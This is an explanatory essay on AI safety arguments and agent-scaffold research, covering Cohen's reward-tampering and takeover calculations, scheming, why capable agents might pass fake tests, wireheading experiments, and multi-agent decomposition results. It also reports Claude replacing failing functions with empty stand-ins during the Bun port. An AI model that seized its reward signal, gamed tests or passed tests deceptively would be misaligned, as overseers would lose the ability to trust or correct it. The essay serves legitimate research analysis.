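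The result is similar if later rewards gradually lose weight instead of stopping at a cut-off. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Honest work is then worth 0.6/(1−0.99) = 60, and seizing the signal is worth slightly more, at 0.99⁵⁰/(1−0.99) ≈ 60.5.

An attempt can also fail. Let p be the chance of success, and suppose that people switch off an agent that fails, so it gets no more reward. The expected total from an attempt is then p × (H − 50). The threshold is 150 steps at p = 0.9 and 350 at p = 0.7. At p = 0.6 or below, honest work has the higher expected total however long the horizon. A weak agent with a long horizon would therefore keep working honestly because an attempt is too likely to fail, while a strong agent would do so if its horizon were below the threshold.

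Cohen therefore sees a short horizon as one way to avoid this danger. He finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the sake of its reward in the next hour. But he warns that if the agent can tamper with whatever marks the end of the hour, developers should worry about how long that would take, because it may take much less time than a takeover.

Cohen's own design puts the agent in a sealed room with a human operator. When the operator presses the button to leave, the agent's episode ends before the door opens. By the time any information gets out, the agent can no longer influence any reward it cares about. It can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because the amount of experience an agent learns from is separate from how far ahead it looks for reward. But in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, Cohen agreed that such an agent could not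 deal with the economy at high speed, since everything useful has to pass through the operator.

Training over long periods might also give a model goals that extend further into the future than the training did. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whose risk estimates Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini adjusted, examined such goals in a 2023 report on scheming, his term for AI that performs well in training to gain power later. He defines an episode as the period over which training pushes the model to optimise. Training on day-long episodes doesn't directly reward a model for what happens next week, so a goal about next week would have to be a by-product of how the model generalises.

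Longer episodes can reduce some risks and increase others. If an episode lasts a year, training can shape how the model pursues goals on the scale of a week. But the model also has to learn to weigh consequences months ahead, and a goal without an end date may be easier to learn than one that expires on day 365. Training will not correct this as long as caring about later years doesn't reduce the model's reward within the episode. A year may also be long enough for an agent to gain reward by taking over, in which case even an agent that cares about nothing beyond the episode is dangerous.

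### Why tests may not reveal the danger

Cohen and four co-authors, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, applied the argument to policy in a short article in *Science*. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general. These are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time. Long-horizon reinforcement learning is the central example. Cohen and colleagues think that testing a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is unlikely to uncover a tendency to deceive people and escape their control, so they propose barring developers from building one.

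A test of whether an agent would escape has to either give it a real opportunity or fake one. A real opportunity is dangerous because the agent might take it. A fake one is informative only if the agent doesn't realise it is fake. In the calculation above, an agent that recognises a sealed test puts its chance of success at zero, so honest work is its best choice. A harmless agent would also work honestly, so the testers couldn't distinguish between the two.

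Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that tests that trick agents might work well for years. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that such tests catch the most advanced agents of the day, but those results would not apply to the first agent that recognized the trick. That agent would only have to understand that people deploy the systems that pass.

This claim applies only to agents that can recognise a test, so tests of weaker agents are still informative about those agents. The argument is also hard to check, because if it is right, a very capable planner would pass every test, so passing cannot count as evidence against it. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as examining the network's internals or studying whether training produces planners like this at all.

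### Models that only imitate

Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that ideally nobody would use his suggestions for safer reinforcement learning and everyone would stick with imitation, which is simpler than any of his designs. No human has ever taken over the world, so an AI trained to imitate humans would do so only if it badly mispredicted what a human would do.

Cohen also discussed a compromise called quantilization, in which the agent imitates people only at their best, for example as they act in the top 10 per cent of cases by reward. The selection could be much stricter, picking out behaviour that people would produce once in a trillion cases. But an imperfect imitator always gives some small probability to actions that no person would take, because it cannot rule them out. If it gives such an action a one-in-a-million chance, a one-in-a-trillion selection leaves that action available,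 and the agent would then pursue reward without the protection of imitation. He thinks developers could avoid this problem with an imitator that asks for more demonstrations when it is uncertain.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from the end of 2024, applies the case for imitation to language models. It builds on *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, which the same writer published about five months after ChatGPT came out. The earlier post argued that language models are relatively safe because people can read the text they work with, and because training them to predict puts little pressure on them to exceed human ability or develop aims of their own.

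According to the 2024 essay, combining many calls does not change this much, because the model behind each call was trained only to produce a good next word, and nothing in that training made it better at preparing an advantage for a later call. The essay acknowledges that language models often say false things, but reports seeing only naive falsehoods, none of which served a long-term plan.

Open-ended reinforcement learning, as the essay calls it, rewards a model for solving complex problems by whatever reasoning works. Planning ahead helps to solve such problems, so training strengthens it. The model's ability also no longer tends to level off at the human level, because a better solution earns more reward even if no person could have found it.

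In the discussion, one reader asked why the essay accepts RLHF, which is also reinforcement learning. The writer answered that RLHF mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows in a helpful way, whereas open-ended training aims to make it more capable. The difference in horizon partly supports this distinction, because a rater who scores a single reply gives the model no credit for anything that happens later in the conversation. But developers can lengthen the task gradually, so there is no obvious point at which one kind of training becomes the other.

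Another reader observed that models such as o1 learn to give correct answers, not to bring about results in the world, so the familiar fears are "not fully in play". The writer largely agreed, and ranked three kinds of training from safest to least safe: text prediction, reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, and reinforcement learning on real-world tasks. The last seemed likely to become common soon. Cohen's third premise gives a reason for that order. A model that only does mathematics is in much the same position as the chess program, but a model rewarded for running a business has to understand the people and machines that measure its success.

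However, imitation limits a model's abilities less than it seems to. The interviewer for the Center for AI Policy pointed out that predicting the next word of a news article from 1946 draws on knowledge of that year, and nothing obviously stops a model from becoming better at such predictions than any person. Cohen agreed that an imitator might need more intelligence than its output ever shows. He also thought that someone might release that hidden ability, perhaps quite easily, by retraining the model towards another objective. He called the chatbots of the time "a kind of unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but strong mainly because they imitate human text.

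People deliberately built structures around language models, called scaffolds, that turned them into agents. According to a later comment on *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, this made the post partly wrong about agency. That counts against the post's forecast, but it doesn't show that a model trained only on text develops long-term aims when someone puts it in a scaffold.

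Cohen makes the same distinction among schemes like Christiano's, where weaker systems oversee stronger ones. If every system in the chain imitates people, he expects the result to resemble an organisation of people, and he supports it. If the systems are reinforcement learners, one of them may eventually become able to seize control of the rewards. It could then give all its overseers the maximum reward, and they would only have to do nothing. This assumes that the overseers act to increase their future reward. In Christiano's version, the reward for each action depends only on a judgement of that action, so the overseers would have no incentive to allow a takeover that raised their reward fifty steps later, provided they actually learn to consider only that judgement.

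### Whether trained networks pursue reward

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the agent seeks reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward. Turner does not expect ordinary training to produce agents like this.

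His reason has to do with how training uses the number. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, the program adjusts the network's weights after an action in proportion to

(return − usual return) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken.

The gradient is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. The reward only determines how far to move, and whether forwards or backwards. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it. An action it never tries has no effect on the weights. If an agent in the room with the box never holds up a sheet of paper during training, nothing teaches it to do so. One of the Hear This Idea hosts compared the process to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where no dog has to learn that treats exist.

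Cohen said in that interview that the disagreement is partly verbal. He would say that an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess, and others would mean the same thing by saying that it just wants to win at chess. He prefers his wording because it draws attention to the very strong bias the agent needs to ignore every other explanation of its reward.

Cohen's more substantial answer returns to the video games. An agent that meets one new game after another has to learn each game's goal while it plays, so it must use something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of that goal. That evidence is a physical signal, which the agent could interfere with. A chat assistant might take the words "perfect, that's great" from its user as the sign of success and could then look for other ways to make its microphone pick up those words. Cohen also doubts that an agent could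 get far more reward than any person without in some sense trying to get reward.

The hosts raised evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and acts only on what has really happened. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for people to have evolved to seek them out. A training program with a good model of the world could simulate such situations and train the agent on them in advance, so it could much more quickly remove habits that fail to maximise reward. This answer applies better to systems that train on imagined experience than to networks that learn only from actions they have tried.

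In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a network directly without first learning to predict the effects of its actions. His argument does not cover an agent that predicts those effects and searches for the plan with the highest expected reward, because such an agent is built to pursue reward. The narrower claim still matters for language models, because PPO is a standard method for RLHF.

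Even within those limits, simple agents can learn to wirehead. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested PPO agents with a signal that worked like satisfied hunger and had a provable cap on the total reward it could give. In both tasks, the agents learned to fill the signal themselves. A signal they could fill was worse than no signal at all, but a modest penalty for resetting it brought them back to the task. This fits Turner's account of training, since an agent that happens to try the shortcut is rewarded and takes it more often. It is weaker evidence for Cohen's account, which concerns an agent that infers from its data that a shortcut must exist and plans towards one it has never taken. The penalty's effect suggests that developers can remove the incentive to tamper in simple settings. The penalty would have to be much larger for an agent that expects a very long stream of reward.

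Much of the dispute comes down to which kind of agent each premise describes.

| Premise | An ideal planner | A trained network |
|---|---|---|
| It forms good hypotheses about its reward | True by definition | More likely if its tasks make it work out new goals as it goes |
| It gathers information when that is worth the cost | True by definition | Depends on whether training rewarded this sort of exploration |
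| It takes the proximal model seriously | Depends on which explanations it finds simple | Uncertain, since it may pursue the task without any idea of reward |
| It can test the models cheaply | Depends on its surroundings and its horizon | The same |
| Some plan would secure the signal | Depends on the world and on the actions open to it | The same |
| It could carry out the plan against resistance | Depends on how capable it is | The same |

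The work behind the argument is mostly about ideal planners. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, find the same incentive in theoretical constructions of general intelligence that no real computer could run, though they think someone will probably find workable approximations. For a language model trained on long tasks, the first three rows are predictions about what the training produces. Longer and more varied tasks make the first two more plausible, because the model has to find out what counts as success as it goes along. Turner's objection casts doubt on the third, which a model could lack and still become very good at long tasks.

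## The forecast that agents would be trained end to end, and the record since

Christiano's case for agents assumed that people would keep designing how an agent's parts fit together. Oliver Habryka challenged this in the comments under Christiano's 2023 post. He expected developers to train the whole agent based on the results it got. Both men made forecasts specific enough to check.

### Habryka's objection

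Habryka replied that Christiano's description of agents with readable parts barely fit even the agents that existed then. He wrote that AutoGPT "does not actually work" and that splitting tasks into parts improved performance on almost none of them. He did not count a well-worded prompt as decomposition. He had looked for some time for a task on which separate calls for subproblems beat a good prompt, but had not found one that wasn't contrived.

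He also doubted that the models inside these agents were doing tasks people understand. He thought a chat assistant trained on human ratings pursued a messy mix of aims, including flattering the user. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, solved programming problems in one go, faster than he could type and in a way that looked alien to him as a programmer.

Training already favoured short replies, which Habryka thought pushed models to plan inside the network instead of in writing. He expected developers to go further and train agents in complicated, game-like environments until they learned long-term planning. People would still call the results language-model agents, but he saw no reason why such agents would keep splitting tasks into readable pieces. He also expected their written reasoning to reflect less and less of what produced their answers.

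If Habryka was right that agents would be trained end to end, Christiano's relaxed attitude to progress on agents was a mistake. Habryka thought more end-to-end training was the fastest way to better agents, and he ranked it "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone hoping to audit or align the result. He thought encouraging agents in general would speed up that kind of training. On balance he still favoured publishing what models can do, but he wanted Christiano to endorse only agents that break tasks into steps people can read. Christiano revised the post to make clear that he meant better scaffolds, and wrote that understanding those was at best marginally relevant to systems trained end to end.

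Another commenter offered as a counterexample Voyager, a 2023 project in which a language model played Minecraft by reading a text description of the game and writing code to control the player. Its designers had tested it without parts of the scaffold and found that those parts mattered. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that it reflected an "access gap", because outsiders could write scaffolds but could not retrain the model. He guessed that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would do a lot of reinforcement learning and add a thin scaffold that contributed little. The commenter agreed that an agent trained end to end could do better, but thought that training one was so expensive that someone would usually get there first with a scaffold.

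### What Christiano was prepared to bet on

Christiano saw AI heading towards systems that imitate the steps of human thinking and combine them. He conceded that elaborate agents added only a little so far, but chain of thought, simple decomposition and tool use already mattered, and he expected the trend to continue. When Habryka suggested a bet, he gave several predictions:

- The gap between a snap answer and an answer reached with chain of thought, tools or decomposition will keep growing.
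- End-to-end optimisation will make at most a marginal difference to performance, probably smaller than that of RLHF.
- Models trained end to end by reinforcement learning will still reason in steps that are at least superficially comprehensible, break tasks into comprehensible pieces, and use tools through human interfaces.
- There is about a 50 per cent chance that decomposition in which each call sees only part of the context will obviously help about as much as chain of thought does.

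Christiano therefore accepted that developers might train agents end to end. He disagreed with Habryka about how much they would gain from it and how readable the agents would remain, and he said the argument felt "a bit semantic".

### Reinforcement learning on the chain of thought

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 in September 2024, a model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74 per cent with a single attempt at each. According to OpenAI, o1 learned during training to break hard steps into simpler ones, notice its mistakes and change its approach when stuck.

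OpenAI published little about how it did this, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET notes that observers thought the training used human examples of step-by-step reasoning. The explainer *o1 a technical primer* infers that o1 has no separate search program, and that reinforcement learning made the model better at searching within its own written reasoning.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was much more open. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that the company trained without first giving the model worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. They placed no other constraint on the reasoning.

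For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. The training program compared each attempt's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the whole attempt more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. For example, if a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an A of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets about +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

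R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers grew longer, it began to check its work and try alternatives, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

These results count heavily against Christiano's forecast of marginal gains. Some of R1-Zero's improvement probably came from learning to present an answer, since it started from a model that had only been trained to predict text. But GPT-4o had already been trained as a chat model, and o1 outperformed it by a similar margin. Both results are in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The evidence is weaker for work that is harder to score. In OpenAI's comparison, raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks.

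Christiano had also thought that models' skill at chain of thought came almost entirely from copying people, not from new strategies learned through reinforcement learning. R1-Zero does not settle whether he was right. It had no worked solutions to copy during reinforcement learning, but it had already been trained on a vast amount of human text, which includes people checking their work and changing their minds, so reinforcement learning may have selected habits it had already learned by imitation.

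Christiano's prediction that the reasoning steps would be "superficially" comprehensible was more accurate. R1-Zero's reasoning looked much like a person working through a problem, but it was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the reasoning readable, DeepSeek first trained R1, the released model, on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then rewarded it for using a higher share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance. Even readable steps may not reveal how a model reached its answer.

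OpenAI found that o1 kept improving the longer it reasoned before answering, which supports Christiano on the widening gap. The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is less direct evidence, because the two models differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. A reader of the thread later cited a benchmark in which tools became more useful as models grew and took more turns with them.

### How much reinforcement learning has grown

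OpenAI also found that o1 improved smoothly as the company used more computing power for reinforcement learning. It plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount by the same factor. Such a curve gives developers a reason to keep adding computing power, although the amount needed for further gains rises steeply. The announcement does not say how much computing power OpenAI used.

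The direction of the change in training is clearer than its scale. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that the developers of Kimi K3, a large open model, saw recent open models advance mainly through better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, while their size stayed at around 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The developers expected that approach to reach a ceiling, so they also made K3 bigger, at 2.8 trillion parameters.

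DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several smaller models by training them to imitate its outputs, and they outperformed the ordinary chat versions of the same models. Christiano had proposed distillation too, but the slow system he planned to distill was a group of weaker models whose work people could read. R1, by contrast, got much of its ability from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

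### Agents made of many calls

Even so, decomposition remained in use. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one large project in detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He estimated that a small team of engineers would need a full year to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and an unreleased Claude model, he did it in 11 days with about 50 workflows, each a loop for one kind of task.

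Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. A separate workflow determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the code compiled, but a reviewer noticed that it would free memory that another library was still using.

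The first full run went wrong within about two minutes, because copies of Claude sharing a folder used version-control commands that disrupted one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked for everything to compile, Claude replaced the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. In such cases Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. The first complete translation did not work at all. After he removed the circular dependencies between its parts, the compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among 64 copies of Claude. Two days after the tests first ran on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. All the tests eventually passed on six platforms, and Sumner merged the new code.

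The programmer Willison (2026) examined his own installation of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it contained the Rust version of Bun. This confirms that the code is in use, but is little evidence of its quality. The task also suited this method unusually well, because Bun already had a working version to copy and a test suite with a million assertions. Nobody ran a single agent on the same job for comparison. The port therefore cannot settle Christiano's 50 per cent bet, which was about how much decomposition helps.

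The port does show the kind of agent Habryka doubted would last. Its division of labour resembles a human software team's, its instructions are in plain language, and Sumner deliberately withheld context from the reviewers. But the basic loop fits into a few lines of code, and the rest depends on what the model can already do. In that respect the port is close to Habryka's forecast of a thin scaffold around a heavily trained model.

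### When the model learns to divide the work

Sumner decided how to divide the work on Bun, but Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained a model to make such decisions. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), presents Agent Swarm, in which a main agent splits a task into subproblems and has subagents work on them at the same time. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* page describes the resulting organisation as "designed by AI itself". In the next version, K2.6, the main agent can direct up to 300 subagents through as many as 4,000 steps.

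Moonshot can retrain its own model freely, so lack of access cannot be why its system uses many calls. Moonshot kept the decomposition and applied reinforcement learning to it. This weakens the explanation Habryka gave for Voyager.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this kind of training up to May 2026. Zhang considers Kimi the clearest public case of a main agent that learned to coordinate others. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how Codex, by then a coding agent, and Claude Code run several agents in parallel, but do not disclose whether they train the coordination by reinforcement learning. Zhang adds that nobody has independently verified Moonshot's figures for its swarm.

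In the original Kimi method, Moonshot trained only the main agent on results and kept the subagents frozen. The main agent therefore learned from reports whose style and meaning did not change. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) points out that this can cause a mismatch if the updated model later plays both roles, because the main agent then directs subagents that differ from those it trained with.

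Researchers have since trained the subagents too. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) trains one model as the main agent and another as the subagent that searches the web, each with its own rewards. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a team of models receives a single reward at the end for success or failure. *From Delegation to Coordination* uses one model for both roles, rewards the main agent for the team's result, and adjusts the subagents' training according to what each contributed.

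When a team of agents shares a single reward, training can discourage a subagent's good work or reinforce its bad work. If a subagent finds the decisive document but the main agent ignores its report and answers wrongly, the team gets no reward, and training makes the useful search less likely. Training also makes a worthless report more likely if the main agent happens to answer correctly despite it. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) addresses this by giving the search subagents separate feedback from a teacher model, which learned the job in a simpler workflow. The main agent and the agent that writes the answer still learn from results. The combined method scored 2.61 percentage points higher than a baseline that trained a simpler chain of agents by reinforcement learning.

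| System | Who divides up the task | What training on results changes |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | The model, within its own reasoning | The whole model |
| Bun port, in Sumner | Sumner and Claude, in written workflows | Nothing during the port |
| Agent Swarm, in *Kimi K2.5* | The main agent | The main agent, while its subagents stay frozen |
| *Multi-Agent Deep Research* | The main agent | Both models, separately |
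| *From Delegation to Coordination* | The main agent | One model that plays both roles |
| *MultiAgent-OPD* | The main agent | One shared model, with a teacher's feedback on searches |

### Both forecasts at once

Habryka's and Christiano's forecasts were each partly right. Developers did train for results and gained a great deal by it, as Habryka predicted. Models also went on writing out their steps, and readable division of labour became more important, as Christiano predicted. Both trends appear in Kimi and the research systems, where agents have more parts and developers train more of those parts on results. This may not be true of every leading agent, since the training behind coordination in Codex and Claude Code is not public. There is also some movement away from training on results alone, as *MultiAgent-OPD* brings back a judge of intermediate work because the final result is too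 coarse on its own.

Habryka's prediction that planning would move inside the model was partly right. Models now learn to do some of the planning that people used to write into programs. Kimi's main agent, for instance, decides for itself when to call on helpers. But people can still inspect the tasks it hands out, so some of the planning remains visible outside the network.

Models now do more of their reasoning on easier problems without writing it down. One reader of the 2023 thread later argued that the forecast had largely failed, because models still could not reliably chain several facts together without written reasoning. The reply was that a model forced to answer immediately now gets almost all questions right, and needs visible reasoning only for the hardest. Christiano had similarly expected that written reasoning would become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty,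 as models learned to answer them in one step, while harder questions would still require it.

The combination weakens the part of Christiano's argument for safety that relied on people designing the connections between small models. If the main agent learns which subagents to call and what to ask them, training shapes those connections too. If the subagents are trained alongside it, training could produce reports that work well between the agents but mean something different to a human reader. People could still inspect the work through readable messages, but no one would have specified in advance what each part was supposed to do.

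Newer methods take a familiar scaffold, a main agent with helpers, and train it for results. An improvement to a human-designed scaffold can therefore become the starting point for the kind of training Habryka wanted to avoid. This makes Habryka's warning about encouraging agents in general more plausible, and it counts against Christiano's view that knowledge about scaffolds would hardly help anyone train systems end to end.

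## Can a system outdo the models it is made of?

Building a stronger system from weaker models works only if a group of model calls can do more than a single call. This depends partly on how errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a model gets each step wrong 1 per cent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The model will then complete the task correctly about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

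Now let the model try each step three times and take the majority answer. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least two of them go wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

and all 100 steps succeed about 97 per cent of the time.

But three tries by the same model at the same prompt are rarely independent. Suppose half the errors are shared, so that all three tries make the same mistake on 0.5 per cent of steps, and otherwise each try goes wrong on its own about 0.5 per cent of the time. The chance of a correct result over 100 steps then falls to about 60 per cent. Extra tries hardly help, because the shared mistakes would limit even an unlimited number of tries to about 61 per cent (0.995¹⁰⁰). To do better, developers need a check that makes different mistakes, such as another model, a reworded prompt or a test that runs without a model.

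The amount of work the model does before each vote also matters. In every row below, the model does the whole task three times, with independent errors.

| When the tries go to a vote | Chance that the whole task comes out right |
|---|---|
| After every step | 97% |
| After every 10 steps | 77% |
| Once, after all 100 steps | 30% |

Voting only at the end is worse than not voting at all, because each full run is more likely to be wrong than right and two of the three have to be right. If a reliable test could pick out a correct run, only one of the three would have to be right, and the chance of success would be about 75 per cent. Such a test is often available in programming but usually not in policy advice.

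### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. When earlier researchers asked leading models to write out the whole solution, the success rate fell to zero with more than five or six disks.

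Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call made a single move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the scaffold collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

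pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With a 1 per cent error rate, a million-step run would have about a 34 per cent chance of being perfect if each step required a lead of three votes, and about a 99 per cent chance with a lead of four. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps long tasks practical. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was closer to 0.1 per cent, so a lead of three was enough, and the system made every move correctly.

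Over the full million steps, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, although no step went wrong in both runs of a trial on 10,000 sampled steps. Many of these double errors involved very long or badly formatted answers, which Meyerson and colleagues took as signs that the model had become confused. The scaffold discarded such answers and queried the model again, which removed some of the shared mistakes, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

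The system did something its model could not do in one go. But the prompt supplied the strategy, and a short conventional program can solve the puzzle too. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (working out how to do a task) from execution, and say they tested only execution. The puzzle is also unusually easy to split up, because the next call needs only the positions of the disks. In preliminary work, the team had models propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

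Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, let the model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, decide how to split each problem. One task was to pick out a particular letter from each word in a list and join the letters. The model saw examples of how to split other kinds of problems, but none of this kind. For comparison, the same model used a similar amount of computation to reason through the whole list several times and choose its most consistent answer.

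Splitting began to give more accurate results when the list reached somewhere between 10 and 20 words. On a second task, where the model had to replace each word by its length and then reverse the list, splitting began to help between five and seven words. With shorter lists, splitting and merging introduced more errors than they prevented. The prompt allowed the model to correct mistakes while merging, but a mistake in one part often still appeared in the final answer.

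### Texts too long for one call

Splitting a task is most clearly useful when a model cannot read the whole input. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran the book-summarising experiment described earlier with a version of GPT-3 that could read only a few pages at once. The summaries were usually sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5 per cent of the books.

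That experiment put every book through the same procedure, whereas Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model choose how to divide the text. Their scaffold stores the text as a variable in a Python program and gives the model little more than its length and opening. The model then writes code to search the text, split it and call a language model on the pieces. In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the code and the weaker GPT-5 mini answered most of the sub-calls.

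Two of the tests, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, used texts that GPT-5 could have read in full. The answers depend on nearly every line in OOLONG and on nearly every pair of lines in OOLONG-Pairs.

| System | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with the text in a program, no sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| The same, with one level of sub-calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, with up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 |

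Comparing the second and third rows nearly isolates the effect of decomposition, because the main model, the text and the program are the same and only the sub-calls are new. The sub-calls added 20 points on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs, though the samples were small, at 50 and 20 questions. Sub-calls did not help everywhere. When the open model Qwen3-Coder answered questions about large programs, it scored 66 without sub-calls and 56 with one level of them.

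Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems made up of interdependent parts. By itself the model solved 38.7 per cent. With the scaffold it solved 50.6 per cent, and with added hints on how to split the problems, 65.6 per cent. The results varied widely by subject. Without the hints, the scaffold raised the chess score from 36.6 to 93.0 per cent but cut the mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6. With the hints, the mathematics score rose to 32.0. GPT-5.2 could evidently solve many of the parts when given a good way to divide the problem, but it often failed to find one itself. The ability to run code may also explain some of the gain in chess.

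Splitting a task into more levels can make the results worse. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant sub-calls, long delays and answers that no longer followed the required format. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-Coder did worse on average with deeper recursion. It often made syntax errors, and each further level was another point at which they could spoil the result. GPT-5 made fewer such errors and benefited more from the extra levels.

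This is a problem for a plan that starts with weak models, since a weak model may be too unreliable to manage its own helpers. Training can reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded runs in which Qwen3-Coder had managed the sub-calls. The small model's performance in the same scaffold then improved by a median of 28 per cent across four tests on other material.

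### When several agents beat one

A team of agents can look better than a single agent just because it uses more computing. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and design. They kept the tools, instructions and overall budget the same, so each agent in a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

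Teams did best at financial analysis, where a main agent with helpers scored 63.1 per cent and a single agent scored 34.9 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. One helper could research regulation while others followed different leads, whereas the single agent searched one source at a time and covered too little. In the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored between 39 and 70 per cent lower than a single agent at planning. In one example, a single agent took three turns to look up a recipe, put the materials in place and make the item. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting job was necessary.

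Effects on the other tasks were smaller. The best team gained 9 per cent on web research and 6 per cent on routine office work. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, every team scored 2 to 15 per cent lower. The software figures come from only 20 problems per combination.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a task. This fits with the word-list results, where splitting the task helped only when it was hard enough. But with six sets of tasks, it is difficult to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effect of the type of task. Minecraft planning, for example, had both a high single-agent score, at 57 per cent, and steps that had to be done in order. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores, but it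 correctly identifies the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations they held back to test it.

The design of the team also affected how mistakes spread. In one kind of team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. By a measure based on the agents' logs, these teams multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams in which a main agent checked the results. The gap was much narrower in the final results, where teams typically failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

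The fixed budget suits a company that wants the best answer for its money. It is less suitable for judging amplification, because developers might pay ten times as much for a team whose answers were reliably better training examples. The Minecraft results are still a warning that badly chosen parts can waste even a large budget.

### Problems that do not come apart

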